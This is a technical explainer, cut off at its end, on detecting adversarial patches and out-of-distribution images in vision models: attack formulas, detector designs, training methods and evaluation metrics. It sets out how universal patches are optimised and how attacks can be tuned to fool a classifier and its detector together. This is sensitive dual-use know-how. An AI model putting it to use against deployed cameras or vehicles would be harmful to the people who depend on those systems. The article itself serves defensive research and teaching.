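# Detecting Adversarial Patches and Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Vision Models During Training

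## Adversarial patches, out-of-distribution inputs and detection

A vision model takes an image and predicts what it shows. An image classifier gives the whole image one label, while an object detector draws boxes around the objects in the image and labels each one. Both learn from a training set of example images and can fail on images unlike those examples.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image, that someone has optimised to make a model err. An attacker can print it as a sticker for a road sign or a picture on a shirt. Failures can also occur without an attacker when an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of an animal the model never learned. In both cases the model normally still returns an answer, often with high confidence. Detection aims to catch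 the problem before anyone acts on that answer.

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the patch attack in *Adversarial Patch* (December 2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a small printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Researchers had already built spectacle frames that defeated face recognition, but they had to make each pair for one wearer's face. The sticker worked in scenes its makers had never seen, so anyone could print a copy and use it.

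### How an attacker makes a patch

Let I be the clean image, P the patch pattern, and M a mask of the same height and width as the image. The mask holds 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. The patched image I′ is then

I′ = I(1 − M) + PM

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where M is 0, the original pixel survives. Where M is 1, the original pixel disappears and the patch pixel takes its place. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) gives the formula in these letters, and the survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, has the same formula in others.

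Earlier attacks added faint noise δ to the whole image, giving I′ = I + δ. The noise could change every pixel, but by too little for a person to notice. In the threat model of *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a patch attacker may alter only a small region, but can place it anywhere and give its pixels any values. The defender does not know the region's size. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 50 by 50 patch covers about 5% of the area and can turn any pixel in it from black to white. Hardening a model against faint noise does not guarantee protection against such a change, as Brown and colleagues pointed out early on.

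Whole-image noise generally requires control of the digital file, whereas an attacker can make a patch with a printer. People can see the patch, but *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks and defences, regards this as a minor drawback where nobody watches the camera feed, and notes that attackers can pass patches off as logos or graffiti.

A patch that works in any scene is called universal, and the attacker cannot tune it to one photograph. Brown and colleagues therefore optimised theirs over many. At each step the procedure takes a training image, pastes the current patch at a random location with a random rotation and size, and runs the result through the classifier. It then computes the gradient, that is, how the probability of the target class would change with each pixel of the patch, and shifts the patch's pixels in the direction that raises it. The classifier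 itself stays fixed. In symbols, the attacker looks for

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class ("toaster"), and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with patch p pasted at location l after transformation t. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch keeps its effect when the camera moves or the background changes. For physical use, attackers can include lighting and viewpoint changes in the transformations.

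This procedure needs the model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack. To test a black-box attack, where the attacker cannot see inside the model, Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth. The patch transferred, though it had to be larger than in the white-box case. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, did far worse than the optimised patches. They argue that patches work because a classifier must give one label to a scene containing several objects, so it learns to pick out the most salient one, and a patch can be more salient than any real object.

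An attacker can also add a term to the optimization objective that keeps the patch close to an ordinary picture. The resulting patches, which later work calls naturalistic, can look like a dog or a cartoon. Sharma and colleagues observe that the harder attackers try to disguise a patch, the less effective it tends to become.

### Hiding and appearing attacks

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, pasted the toaster patch into a scene and found that the object detector Faster R-CNN still recognised everything correctly. They attributed this to the way Faster R-CNN proposes roughly 20,000 regions and classifies each separately, so a patch designed to change a single label for the whole image affects very few of them. Their own patch attacked both the placement of boxes and the classification of objects. One version, 20 by 20 pixels and optimised to be detected as a television, cut the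 detector's mean average precision (a score for finding and naming objects) from 75.10% to 0.98%.

Most attacks on object detectors now have one of two goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a pedestrian wearing the patch. An appearing attack makes it detect an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign where there is only a poster. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* calls these vanishing and fabrication attacks, and adds a third goal, changing the label of a detected object. The optimisation is much the same as before, but with a different objective. For a hiding attack, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, minimise the detector's confidence, averaged over many images, and add a penalty that makes the patch smooth by keeping neighbouring pixels similar.

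### The threat in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on how far such results carry over to real machines comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One reason is that once a car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. However, the hiding attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. They were also all black-box attacks, so the study is no evidence that the cars would withstand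 an attacker who had obtained the model.

Work from 2026 extends patch attacks to models that control vehicles and robots. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a universal patch raised the rate at which the driving planner DiffusionDrive came unsafely close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, on a benchmark of recorded drives. Patches hardly affected a second planner, although it degraded badly under digital attacks. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch against robot arms that the attacker can place under different objects to choose which task to disrupt, without optimising it again. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker tries to push the robot towards a chosen action, rather than just disrupt its task, whenever the patch is in view. Outside the laboratory, *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the security researcher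 Bill Swearingen makes adversarial patterns for clothing and car wraps that can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

Classifiers lose more accuracy when patched images also contain ordinary noise. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers on existing patches. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, correctly classified 82.70% of clean images, 60.85% of patched images, and 12.49% of patched images with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels). Some of the further drop is presumably due to the noise alone. The patches reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, only from 85.10% to 82.68%. However, they were optimised against three older convolutional networks, so this result does not show how well the transformer would resist patches made for it.

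### Out-of-distribution inputs

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where it shows a class the model never learned, or through covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the conditions have changed, as with noise, fog or a blurred lens. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that may encounter a bicycle when it hasn't learned that class, or familiar objects at night. Formally, for an image x with label y, covariate shift changes the distribution P(x) but leaves P(y | x) unchanged, while semantic shift introduces labels that had probability zero in training.

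An OOD detection method computes a score s(x) for each image and treats the image as in-distribution if s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and as OOD otherwise. Researchers disagree about which images the method should reject. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the mainstream view that it should reject only images of new classes. On this view, a car's vision model that has learned to recognise pedestrians should still recognise them in the rain rather than reject the image. *COOkeD* (2025) follows this convention and treats images with changed lighting, style or quality as in-distribution.

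Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medicine, and Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, show why one might want it. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without pen marks, then tested them on the same kinds of lesions with ink beside them. Purple ink reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

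According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a classifier to be unsure on unrelated images improves its detection of new classes but can significantly hurt its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions. A designer who wants both abilities therefore has to test each one.

Whether a patched image is OOD depends on whether it is judged by its pixels or by the object it shows. A stop sign with a sticker on it is OOD by its pixels, because the training set held no such pattern, and Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples under covariate shift. It is still in-distribution by its object, because the model was trained to recognize stop signs. The mainstream convention goes by the object, so an OOD detection method that accepts the patched sign has made no mistake. A patched image of an animal the model was never trained on is OOD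 by both criteria.

Calling a patched image out-of-distribution can therefore mislead. It implies that the model should refuse to classify the image, although the image has a correct answer that a better model would give. It also implies that methods built to detect foreign objects will detect patches, which they may not. A method that relies on the model's own confidence would accept the toaster sticker, which the model classifies with 99% confidence. Methods that use the model's internal features can also miss things. With one of these, the Mahalanobis score, Anthony and colleagues detected red ink far better than black ink, apparently because red resembles the lesions the classifier attends to. That ink wasn't designed to evade detection, but an attacker could choose a patch's colours for that purpose.

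Kumar and Agarwal use "OOD" in yet another way, to mean patches and noise that were not in the training set of the attack detector (the model that decides whether an input has been tampered with). "Unseen patches" is a clearer name for such patches.

### Four goals of a defence

Suppose a man walks past a camera with a patch on his shirt meant to hide him from an object detector. A defence might classify the whole image as patched or not, locate the patch by estimating the mask M, or remove the patch by painting over that region before the detector runs. It might instead aim only for the detector to draw a box around the man, whether or not the defence has found the patch. *Concept-Based Masking* states this last goal as the condition that the defended model's prediction on the patched image must equal the original model's prediction on the clean one.

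A defence that does well on one measure may not do well on another. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences and found that NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, while NutNet, which was only average at locating them, gave attackers the lowest success rate. Another defence, PAD, did well on digital images, but in tests with printed patches it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them too, which caused the object detector to fail again. Flagging attacks is also limited, because a car that detects and rejects every patched stop sign still has no signal to stop.

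### Three meanings of "during training"

An engineer can train a model to recognise attacks by including patched images, labelled as patched, in the training set. The patches often come from a stored collection of known ones. Kumar and Agarwal, for example, trained attack detectors on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images with one particular patch, then tested them on that patch and on others.

Engineers can also train a model to recognise foreign images using data that contains no patches. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about auxiliary images that belong to none of its classes. Another method gives these images an extra label, called a reject class. For their lesion classifiers, Anthony and colleagues took the auxiliary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Yang and colleagues caution that results depend heavily on how the auxiliary images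 relate to the foreign images the model later receives.

Both approaches assume that the training set can be trusted. When an attacker may have tampered with it, detection "during training" can also mean finding the manipulated examples in the training set. In a poisoning attack, someone adds such examples to the data so that the model learns something false. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The trigger may look just like an adversarial patch, but it works because the model learned to respond to it in training, whereas an adversarial patch exploits weaknesses that can exist even in a model trained on clean data.

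### How to read the scores

A small example illustrates most of the measures. An attack detector gives each of nine photographs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four carry a patch and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are clean and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The operator flags every photograph that scores above 0.5.

The true positive rate is the share of patched images that the attack detector flags, which here is three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake, which here is one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would flag all four patched images but raise the false positive rate to 40%.

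AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the patched image scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. A perfect attack detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are. With a false positive rate of 20%, a camera that records 1,000 clean frames raises 200 false alarms.

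The OOD literature often reverses which images count as positives and which as negatives. Yang and colleagues count normal images as positives, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD images that the system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

Average precision (AP) and attack success rate (ASR) measure how patches affect the object detector. Suppose each of the four patched photographs shows one person, whom the patch is meant to hide. The object detector finds two of them and misses two, so the ASR is 50%. It also draws one false box. Ranked from most to least confident, its three boxes are right, wrong and right. The share of boxes so far that are right is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of people, which is (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 42%. Under AP@0.5, the score that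 Zheng and colleagues report, a box counts as right if it and the true box share at least half of the area that they cover together. Mean average precision is the average of AP over all classes.

If the system now rejects every image that scores above 0.5, and the two missed people are in the photographs that scored 0.9 and 0.3, only the attack in the 0.3 photograph goes unnoticed. The ASR then falls to 25% if a rejection counts as a failed attack. Whether it should count depends on the attacker's goal, since someone who only wants to stop a camera from producing results gains from every rejection.

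## Training a classifier to reject perturbed images

To reject an image, a classifier needs an output besides its ordinary classes. In 2017, researchers proposed two ways to provide one. The first adds a reject class and trains the classifier to assign perturbed images to it. The second leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small attack detector on the activations of its inner layers. The researchers tested both mostly on perturbations too faint for a person to notice, but defences against patches also use these ideas.

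### How a reject class changes a decision

Suppose a classifier labels traffic signs as stop, yield or speed limit. For each image it computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. An attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the scores are 2 for stop, 3 for yield and 0.5 for speed limit. The probabilities are 25%, 69% and 6%, so the classifier labels the image as yield.

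A fourth output, a reject class trained on altered images, might score 4 on this photograph. Its probability would then be 65%, with "yield" falling to 24%, "stop" to 9% and "speed limit" to 2%, so the classifier would reject the image. On the unaltered photograph, "stop" might score 5, the other two signs 1 and 0.5, and the reject class 0, so "stop" would win with 97%. (In a real classifier, training with the extra label would also shift the other three scores.) An attacker who wants the answer "yield" must now raise its score above those of both "stop" and the reject class.

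### NULL labelling

In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) add a NULL label to protect models from black-box attacks prepared on a substitute classifier. They argue that labelling every perturbed image as NULL would make the classifier reject ordinary test images, which also differ slightly from the training images. The probability they assign to NULL therefore grows with the size of the perturbation.

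The classifier first trains on clean images only. The defender then attacks a held-out set of images, changing one pixel at a time until the classifier errs, and records the share of pixels changed in each attack. These shares define a function f. If 60% of the attacks succeeded by changing less than 5% of the pixels, then f(5%) = 0.6, and an image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.6. Finally, the defender goes through the training images again, using either the clean image or a freshly perturbed copy with equal probability. The number of pixels changed in each perturbed copy is random, up to the point where f reaches 1.

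For a perturbed image with NULL probability p, the target probabilities are

- true class: q(1 − p)
- each other real class: (1 − q)(1 − p)/(K − 1)
- NULL: p

where K is the number of real classes and q is the probability that the true class gets on a clean image. Take the three traffic signs with q = 0.9. A lightly perturbed stop sign with p = 0.2 has the target 72% stop, 4% for each other sign and 20% NULL, so the classifier should still answer "stop". With p = 0.6 the target is 36% stop, 2% for each other sign and 60% NULL. The preferred answer switches from "stop" to NULL where p = q/(1 + q), or about 47%.

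Hosseini and colleagues tested NULL labelling on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, rising from 99.35% to 99.46% on the digits and falling from 97.77% to 97.37% on the signs. Against an undefended digit classifier, 66% of targeted attacks transferred from the substitute model when the attacker changed 10% of the pixels. With NULL labelling, no attack on the digits transferred. On the traffic signs, attacks that changed a few pixels almost never transferred, and attacks that made small changes to every pixel succeeded less than 10% of the time. The remaining errors came from medium-sized perturbations, which were too large for the classifier to recover the true class but too small for it to output NULL. These tests did not include an attacker with full access to the defended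 model.

### The outlier class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar design from statistics. They showed that a standard test for whether two samples come from the same distribution can distinguish attacked inputs from training data, usually with about 50 attacked inputs. The test cannot identify which inputs in a batch were attacked, so they added an "outlier class" to do that.

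They trained a first model on clean data and attacked it to produce perturbed training examples. They then trained a second model on batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third perturbed, with all the perturbed examples labeled as the outlier class, and computed new attacks against it using two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. JSMA changes only a few pixels, about 20 of the 784 in an MNIST image, but may change them a lot.

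The outlier class caught over 80% of attacks on MNIST images and on medical measurements, but it rarely caught attacks on Android malware. On MNIST, the only image dataset of the three, it caught at least 99.78% of FGSM images and 83.76% of JSMA images. It wrongly rejected 0.5% of clean digits, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The FGSM figure probably overstates the protection, because FGSM only pushes an image away from its true class and may push it into the outlier class. The outlier class still made the malware attacks harder, since the attacker had to change 5.8 features of a program on average instead of 2.3.

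Grosse and colleagues also trained on one attack and tested on the other. A model trained on JSMA caught 96.6% of FGSM images at a typical strength, but a model trained on FGSM caught only 9.63% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, concludes that the method remains vulnerable to new attacks because it needs examples of an attack first. It adds that the tests used small models with few classes.

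### A null class trained without attacks

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, tried to avoid this dependence by training the extra class on images that no attacker had made. The paper illustrates the idea with a toy problem in which each image has three pixels, so every possible image is a point in a cube. In one class, a pair of neighbouring pixels gets brighter, and in the other, a pair gets darker. Real examples fill only small parts of the cube, but an ordinary classifier divided all of it between the two classes, so it labelled some points near true "brighter" examples as "darker". When half of the training images were random noise labelled null, each class shrank to a small region around its real examples.

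For MNIST, Roos made null images from random noise, from the average of two different digits, and from digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Noise alone gave little protection against FGSM. Adding the averaged and shuffled digits reduced misclassifications almost to zero, while accuracy on clean digits stayed near 99%. However, the model also rejected nearly every image with a perturbation above 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, including many that a person could read easily.

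Roos computed the attacks on an ordinary classifier and then tested the null-class models on the resulting images, so none of the attacks was optimised against the defence. The results may also depend partly on MNIST, where almost every pixel is black or white, because averaging two digits and applying FGSM both produce grey pixels. Intermediate values are normal in photographs, which Roos did not test.

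Later work changed the number of extra classes and how they are trained. *Playing it Safe* (2019) evaluates a classifier with an "abstain" option against attackers who know about that option. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave a classifier several abstain classes and a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that covers every perturbation within a stated limit. Adding more classes can fail because the model may not make full use of them, so they added a term to the training objective that encourages it to. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) describes a more recent example of the simpler version with one extra class, a digit classifier with an eleventh output, trained on digits with black and white reversed.

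### A small network on the inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, kept classification and detection apart. They trained a classifier as usual and froze its weights. Next they computed an attacked copy of every training image, which gave them a dataset that was half clean and half attacked. A small convolutional network, the attack detector, branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers and outputs p_adv, the probability that the image has been tampered with. Its training minimises the cross-entropy loss

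L = −[ t log p_adv + (1 − t) log(1 − p_adv) ]

where t is 1 for an attacked image and 0 for a clean one. If an attacked image gets p_adv = 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gets 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

On CIFAR-10, the attack detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for every attack that reduced it below 10%. Half of the test images were clean, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues objected that Metzen and colleagues did not report the false alarm rate separately.

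The second test used larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The detector was at least 85% accurate, except on one faint attack, where it did no better than guessing. Another detector, trained on a stronger version of the same attack, reached 78% on the faint one, so the faint perturbation was detectable and the first detector had failed to learn the pattern.

The best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for FGSM and its iterative version, and a later one for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) avoids choosing a layer by putting a detector on every hidden layer and combining their outputs. Its average accuracies were 92.74% and 90.53% on two datasets. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in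 Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026), which deals with networks split between devices, attacks on the features at earlier layers were easier to detect.

As with the outlier class, detection transferred better in some directions than in others. On the ImageNet photographs, an attack detector trained on FGSM scored 89% on FGSM but 61% on one version of DeepFool, while one trained on that version of DeepFool scored 85% on DeepFool and 84% on FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, training on DeepFool transferred poorly to the other attacks, so no single attack was best to train on. The effect of perturbation size was more consistent. Detectors trained on faint perturbations generally caught stronger ones of the same kind, but those trained on strong perturbations often missed faint ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same problem for a similar design by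 Gong and colleagues.

### Fresh attacks during training

An attacker who has access to the attack detector can try to fool it and the classifier together. Metzen and colleagues modelled this by having the attacker maximise

(1 − σ) J_cls(x, y) + σ J_det(x, 1)

Here J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true class y, and J_det(x, 1) is the attack detector's loss when the correct label is "attacked". The second term is large when the attack detector classifies the image as clean. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 30% and the attack detector's accuracy to almost 50%, which is chance level.

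Their remedy, dynamic adversary training, replaces the stored set of attacked images with new ones made at every step. For each small batch of training images, the procedure:

1. selects each image for attack with probability 0.5;
2. picks σ at random between 0 and 1;
3. computes the perturbation from the current gradients of both the classifier and the attack detector;
4. updates the attack detector on the resulting mixture of clean and attacked images.

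Because the attack detector keeps changing, the same photograph gets a different perturbation each time it comes up. In this kind of training, the attack detector can repeatedly lose its ability to detect old attacks as it learns to detect new ones, but Metzen and colleagues found that training became stable without careful tuning. The trained attack detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ they tried, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

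Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the basic design in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and found that the detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of a stronger one, with a 28% false alarm rate.

### Recent revisions

Some detectors are designed to depend less on the attacks used in training. In *Discerning the Chaos*, Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained a detector with separate outputs for clean images, attacked images and images with accidental noise. On photographs of faces, after training on FGSM and DeepFool, it detected 95.14% of images from one unseen attack and 84.20% from another, but misclassified about 8% of clean images. On a second face dataset, it detected over 99.9% of images from three unseen attacks, all closely related to FGSM, which it had trained on. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds a simple classifier 51 measurements of the image, such as its frequencies,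 edges and texture, without using the vision model's inner layers. It also reports high accuracy on unseen attacks.

An attack detector built on one classifier's inner layers stops working when the classifier is replaced. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved attack detectors between classifiers and tested them against attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Without adaptation, the detectors had an average AUROC of 30%, which is worse than guessing. Adding a small trained correction between the new classifier and the old detector raised the average to 88%, compared with 84% for detectors trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch was better. All the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues had found that some values of σ, which sets this balance, were far more damaging than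 others, so searching over σ might have lowered these scores.

The closest successor to dynamic training is *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), by the same two researchers. It pairs a fixed classifier with a second one, the verifier, which starts as a copy. During training, each attack tries to make the classifier choose a wrong class and to make the verifier lose the true one. The verifier learns to give these images their correct labels, which makes this a form of adversarial training. In use, the system computes

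A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose)

and rejects the image if A(x) is above a threshold set so that about 5% of clean images are rejected. If the classifier says "yield" and the verifier gives "yield" only 10%, for example, then A(x) is 0.9.

The system let through between 51% and 57% of successful attacks on three datasets when the attacks targeted both networks. That is a high failure rate, but four simpler detectors let through at least 96% when attacked in the same way. Training on fresh attacks accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, the share that got through on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to 99.8%. The gain also depended on the type of perturbation. The verifier had trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and when attacks limited the total change instead, about 95% got through on two of the datasets and 38% on the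 third.

### When the perturbation is a patch

Little of this evidence transfers directly to patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists attack-detecting subnetworks among the defences for image classifiers, but treats imperceptible attacks and patches as separate problems. The nearest evidence comes from the attacks that change a few pixels without a tight limit on their values. The outlier class trained on FGSM missed about 90% of these, which suggests that training on faint noise would prepare a classifier poorly for patches. This comparison is loose, though, because those attacks pick pixels from anywhere in the image, while a patch fills one region.

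The size of a perturbation is harder to define for a patch than for noise. A defender can adjust the strength of noise with one number, and can train on faint noise in the hope of also catching stronger noise. Patches differ in area, position and content, and a small patch may do more harm than a large one. NULL labelling could measure size by the patch's area, with f(5%) as the share of attacks that succeed with a patch covering less than 5% of the image. The classifier would still need training on many different patterns at each size.

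Patches are often universal, which can make the training data less varied. Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 45,000 training images. If an engineer instead pastes one universal patch into all 45,000 images, the network can learn to recognise that pattern rather than patches in general. Dynamic training would supply new patterns but require more computation. A basic attack with faint noise takes about ten gradient steps on one image, whereas a universal patch has to be optimised over many images, and dynamic training would need new patches throughout.

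The structure of the attack detector may also need to change. The ImageNet detector from Metzen and colleagues averages its responses over the whole image before classifying it, which suits noise that is present everywhere. If a patch covers 5% of the image and the detector responds only there, averaging reduces the response to a twentieth of its strength. Training might compensate by making the response to patches very strong, but taking the maximum over all regions, or producing a separate output for each one, would preserve the response more directly.

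Patches also have far more harmless lookalikes than optimised noise does. Optimised noise hardly ever arises by accident, but road signs carry stickers and graffiti, and shirts carry bright prints. A classifier with a reject class, if trained only on clean and patched signs, could learn to reject anything with a sticker on it. The training set therefore needs signs with ordinary stickers under their normal labels, much as Jain and colleagues included accidental noise as a separate category.

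Rejecting a whole image discards useful information when only one region is affected. In a street scene with ten pedestrians, a patch on one shirt would make the system lose its detections of all ten. Designers of object detectors can instead add "patch" to the classes that the model draws boxes around.

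## Training a classifier to recognise out-of-distribution images

Out-of-distribution images for training a reject class are easier to obtain than perturbed images, which a defender has to produce by attacking a classifier. Any photograph of something outside the classifier's classes will do. A classifier can even flag some of these images without extra training, using a score computed from its ordinary outputs.

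### The softmax baseline

The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise trucks, dogs and cats. For a photograph of a truck, its raw class scores (logits) are 5, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. For a photograph of a violin, the logits are 1.2, 1 and 0.8, and the probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%. With a threshold of 70%, the baseline accepts the truck and rejects the violin.

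The baseline fails because many foreign images do not produce such even logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with logits 2, −2 and −3 also gets 97.6% for "truck". A photo of a garden shed might produce these logits if the shed looks slightly like a truck and nothing like a dog or cat. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the classifier has no separate output for images that fit none of its classes.

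In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, then tested whether its softmax confidence could separate leaves from three kinds of foreign image. The AUROC was 77.5% for textures, but 48.2% for cars and 41.5% for flowers, both worse than guessing. (The paper's text instead gives 58% for flowers, which is still poor.) The network's internal features held more information than its softmax confidence. When Shah scored each image by the distance between its features and those of the five most similar training images, the AUROC for flowers was 81%.

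### The energy score

The energy score keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. For logits z₁ to z_K, it is

E(x) = −log( e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K )

and lower values mean that the image looks more familiar. The truck, with logits 5, 1 and 0, has an energy of −5.02. The violin, with 1.2, 1 and 0.8, has −2.11. The shed has −2.02, so the energy score separates it from the truck although softmax confidence cannot. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

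The advantage is much smaller on average. In Shah's test, switching from softmax confidence to energy without retraining changed the AUROC by at most 3.4 percentage points, with a slight fall for flowers. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores on three standard benchmarks and found average AUROCs within about two points of each other.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) argues that scores that need no retraining often need the least compute and are the most practical option for large models. However, these scores can only use what the classifier happened to learn while training on familiar images.

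### Outlier exposure

In outlier exposure, a classifier with K classes trains on in-distribution images x with their labels y and on auxiliary outliers x′. It minimises

L = E[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ E[ −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′) ]

where p_c is the probability of class c, and E is the average over the images. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards correct labels. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

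If the classifier gives an outlier the logits 5, 1 and 0, the second term is 3.02. If the logits are 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the term is 1.11, close to its minimum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Training therefore pushes the logits of outliers together, and the hope is that the classifier will also give even logits to other out-of-distribution images.

Even logits do not guarantee a high energy. An outlier with logits 5, 5 and 5 satisfies the second term perfectly, but its energy is −6.10, which makes it look more familiar than the truck. Energy fine-tuning therefore replaces the second term with two penalties, one for familiar images whose energy is above a limit m_in and one for outliers whose energy is below a limit m_out:

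max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

With m_in = −5 and m_out = −3, the penalty is zero for both the truck and the violin. An outlier with the same logits as the truck would have a penalty of (−3 + 5.02)², or about 4.1.

Shah tried both methods on the leaf classifier, using 1,600 auxiliary photographs of varied objects. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 87.3% for cars, 93.3% for textures and 82.6% for flowers. Energy fine-tuning did better, with 93.8%, 94.2% and 95.2%, although accuracy on leaves fell from 93.4% to 92.3%. Both methods needed a low learning rate, because the outlier term could dominate at a high one. In one run, the classifier's predictions became low-confidence for leaves as well.

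A simpler change achieved much of the gain without any outliers. Shah replaced the softmax with five independent outputs. Each estimates whether the image belongs to one class, so all five can be low at once. This raised the AUROC for flowers to 79.4%, about three points below the result with outlier exposure.

### An explicit OOD class

The classifier can also have an extra class for the auxiliary images, like the reject class for perturbed images. The score is then the probability it assigns to that class.

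In Shah's comparison, the model with an explicit OOD class achieved an AUROC of at least 99.9% on all three foreign sets, none of which it had seen in training. However, the comparison favours this model because Shah retrained it from general-purpose ImageNet weights, whereas outlier exposure only adjusted the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. The task may also suit an extra class unusually well, since all the familiar images show apple leaves and the class could learn to respond to anything else.

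On the standard benchmarks, where the familiar classes are more varied, Wan and colleagues found little difference between the two approaches. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and visually similar foreign images, both had an AUROC of 94.8%. The largest gap in any comparison was 2.3 points, in favour of the explicit class. Using that class gave slightly lower accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images, at 93.8% against 94.6%.

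### Softer labels and separate subspaces

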